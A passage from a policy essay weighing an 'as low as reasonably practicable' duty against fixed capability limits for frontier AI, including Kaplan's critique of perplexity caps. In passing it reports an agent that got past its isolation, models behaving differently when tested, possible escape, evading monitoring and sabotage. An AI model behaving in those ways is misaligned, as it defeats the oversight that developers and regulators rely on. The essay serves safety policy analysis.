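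An ALARP duty also requires less than a high-assurance safety case, since a developer has to show that nothing more is practicable rather than that disaster is very unlikely. Companies would therefore be more likely to comply, and the safeguards they added would be worth having. But a company could comply fully and still leave a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### Standards that date within months

Chemical codes had decades to develop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. ONR and its partners aim to assess a reactor design in two years. If a developer released a major model every six months, it would release four more during a review that long.

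This objection is at least as damaging to fixed limits. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than the 10²⁶ computing operations that trigger California's heaviest duties, even though the law had been in force for less than a year. A statute that requires whatever is reasonably practicable has no such number to go out of date.

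Where no code exists, a developer can argue from first principles, as designers of new reactors do. Regulators could also circulate the lessons of an incident within days. After OpenAI's agent got past its isolation in September, for example, other developers could have checked the same setting at once. But learning from accidents is a reasonable plan only while people can recover from them, and the chemical industry learned some of its most important lessons from explosions, such as the one at Buncefield.

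### A regulator able to refuse

HSE and ONR have inspectors who know the plant, a right to see it, and the power to stop it. Nobody has all of these for frontier AI. The closest substitute so far is an outside assessor whom the company invites in. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors had a high level of access and freely published their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that this had happened. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might still have been unsure.

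A familiar solution to the secrecy problem is an inspector with legal powers, who can read confidential documents without publishing them or showing them to competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a voluntary version, in which the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would be an improvement, but evaluators who are there by invitation cannot block a release.

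Expertise is harder to supply, because many of the people who could judge a safety case for a frontier model work for the companies that would submit one. A reverse burden of proof would help a small regulator refuse a release, but a regulator that often used this power against popular products might soon lose it. Developers can also move training abroad far more easily than an operator can move a refinery. This objection therefore seems mainly about whether governments are willing to build a strong regulator, and it would apply equally to an agency enforcing a capability limit.

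### Tests that may not predict behaviour

Unlike a pump, a capable model may behave differently when it is being tested, so a developer cannot assume that good test results will carry over to use. More testing of the same kind does not solve this.

Developers can rely less on the model's behaviour and more on safeguards that should work however it behaves, such as isolation, limited access and a way to cut off its output. The rocket operator who assumes that the launch will fail reasons the same way. An inspector could also treat the model as a possible saboteur, and ONR already judges the threat of sabotage without probabilities.

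The weakness of this reply is that British security inspectors judge defences against human adversaries, whose abilities they roughly understand. A defence that holds against this year's model may fail against one that is better at finding flaws than its builders are. The reply is convincing while developers can test their isolation with attackers at least as capable as the model inside it, and gets weaker once they can't.

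### The disputes of late 2026

Some staff at frontier AI companies now share these doubts. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources and reported that many staff no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some sources think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

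An ALARP duty is a sensible way to make companies fix the problem if it can be fixed, provided the duty covers training and internal use as well as release. If the problem can't be fixed, the duty would require companies to add safeguards to a system they should not have built.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would agree on the limits and pass each one only after showing that they had enough safeguards. They could relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

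OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity is better. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on one also limits the other.

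Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. The table shows the figures Faisal reports for four OpenAI models, along with an invented cap. The scores come from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

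| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Blocked by a cap at 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Yes |

The cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through two models that scored higher.

Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be highly capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because the formula would include the logarithm of zero. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

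Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that do not do what people intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. As well as loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

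Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still favour the cap as one part of a wider scheme. They argue that a limit on perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least involves a concrete measurement. Their argument is fair where a company judges its own safety case, but it has less force where an independent inspector can reject the case. That inspector would, however, need the same technical skill as the auditor who checks the perplexity.

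### What should change people's minds

Supporters and critics of an ALARP duty both want affordable safeguards in place. They disagree on a few questions that evidence could partly answer.

| Question | Should move supporters towards a fixed limit | Should move critics towards the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk tolerable? | Serious incidents at companies that had every known safeguard | Forecasters with opposing views agree that a particular model is well below the limit |
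| Do safeguards work on stronger models? | Isolation and monitoring fail more often with each generation | Skilled attackers, using the newest models, keep failing to get past them |
| Does practice improve under competition? | Companies drop a costly safeguard when a rival does without it | Companies match a rival's better safeguard within months |
| Can a regulator refuse? | An inspector finds a serious gap and the release goes ahead anyway | A regulator blocks a valuable release and its decision stands |
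| Do tests predict behaviour? | Monitoring in use keeps revealing dangerous behaviour that tests missed | Monitoring in use keeps matching the test results |

Developers could start collecting evidence on the second and last questions now. The first is the most important and the hardest, because the absence of a catastrophe is such weak evidence. Suppose a critic puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% a year, a supporter puts it at 0.1%, and an onlooker thinks each equally likely to be right. After one year without a catastrophe, the onlooker should still think the critic has a 47% chance of being right, and after five years, 37%. By then the models would be so different that the early years might not count for much. Near misses would be far more informative, which is a reason to make companies report them.

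### A limit with a duty beneath it

Governments can combine a fixed limit with an ALARP duty. Koessler and colleagues point out that many industries set an upper threshold for risk and apply an ALARP duty beneath it, as Britain does. For AI, the upper threshold could be a capability instead of a probability. No company could train or use a model beyond it until an independent body was satisfied with the safeguards, and below it every developer would have an ALARP duty.

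The limit and the duty would each cover a weakness in the other. The limit would set a stopping point, which the gross disproportion test cannot do when losses are unbounded. The duty would keep companies from treating everything below the limit as safe, and would address some of the side effects that worry Kaplan. For instance, a company that responded to a cap on pretraining by doing riskier reinforcement learning would have to explain why it had not first fixed its faulty training environments.

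Someone still has to think about likelihood to set the limit in the right place. If a regulator did this using rough risk estimates, a company would need to show only which side of the limit its model was on. HSE's inspectors once used crude estimates of societal risk in a similar way. An error in the regulator's estimates would affect every company at once, so the estimates should be cautious and public.

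A second design would limit the consequences. A developer might sell a model only for a narrow task, on isolated computers, with no means of acting on the outside world. If that capped the worst loss, the break-even calculation would work again, as it does for a hydrogen trial in a few hundred homes. This could suit a model that designs proteins or searches for software flaws on a closed network. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose model that a thief could copy or that might escape, because the loss is capped only while the model stays isolated.

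Relaxing a limit is also risky. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", in which researchers keep finding better training methods while the limit prevents companies from using them, so capabilities could jump once the limit is raised. A regulator could reduce this danger by raising the limit in small steps, with a hold point at each, and by restricting research on training methods, which Larsen and colleagues also propose.

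The harder problem is deciding who may raise the limit. Altman and Brockman would let limits loosen as safety methods improve, but developers, who have the best evidence of improvement, also gain the most from claiming it. A company that had spent heavily on its ALARP duty could also cite that spending as proof that it had earned a higher limit. Doing everything practicable below the limit does not show that the next model would be safe above it, so someone who does not profit from the decision should make it, using separate evidence.
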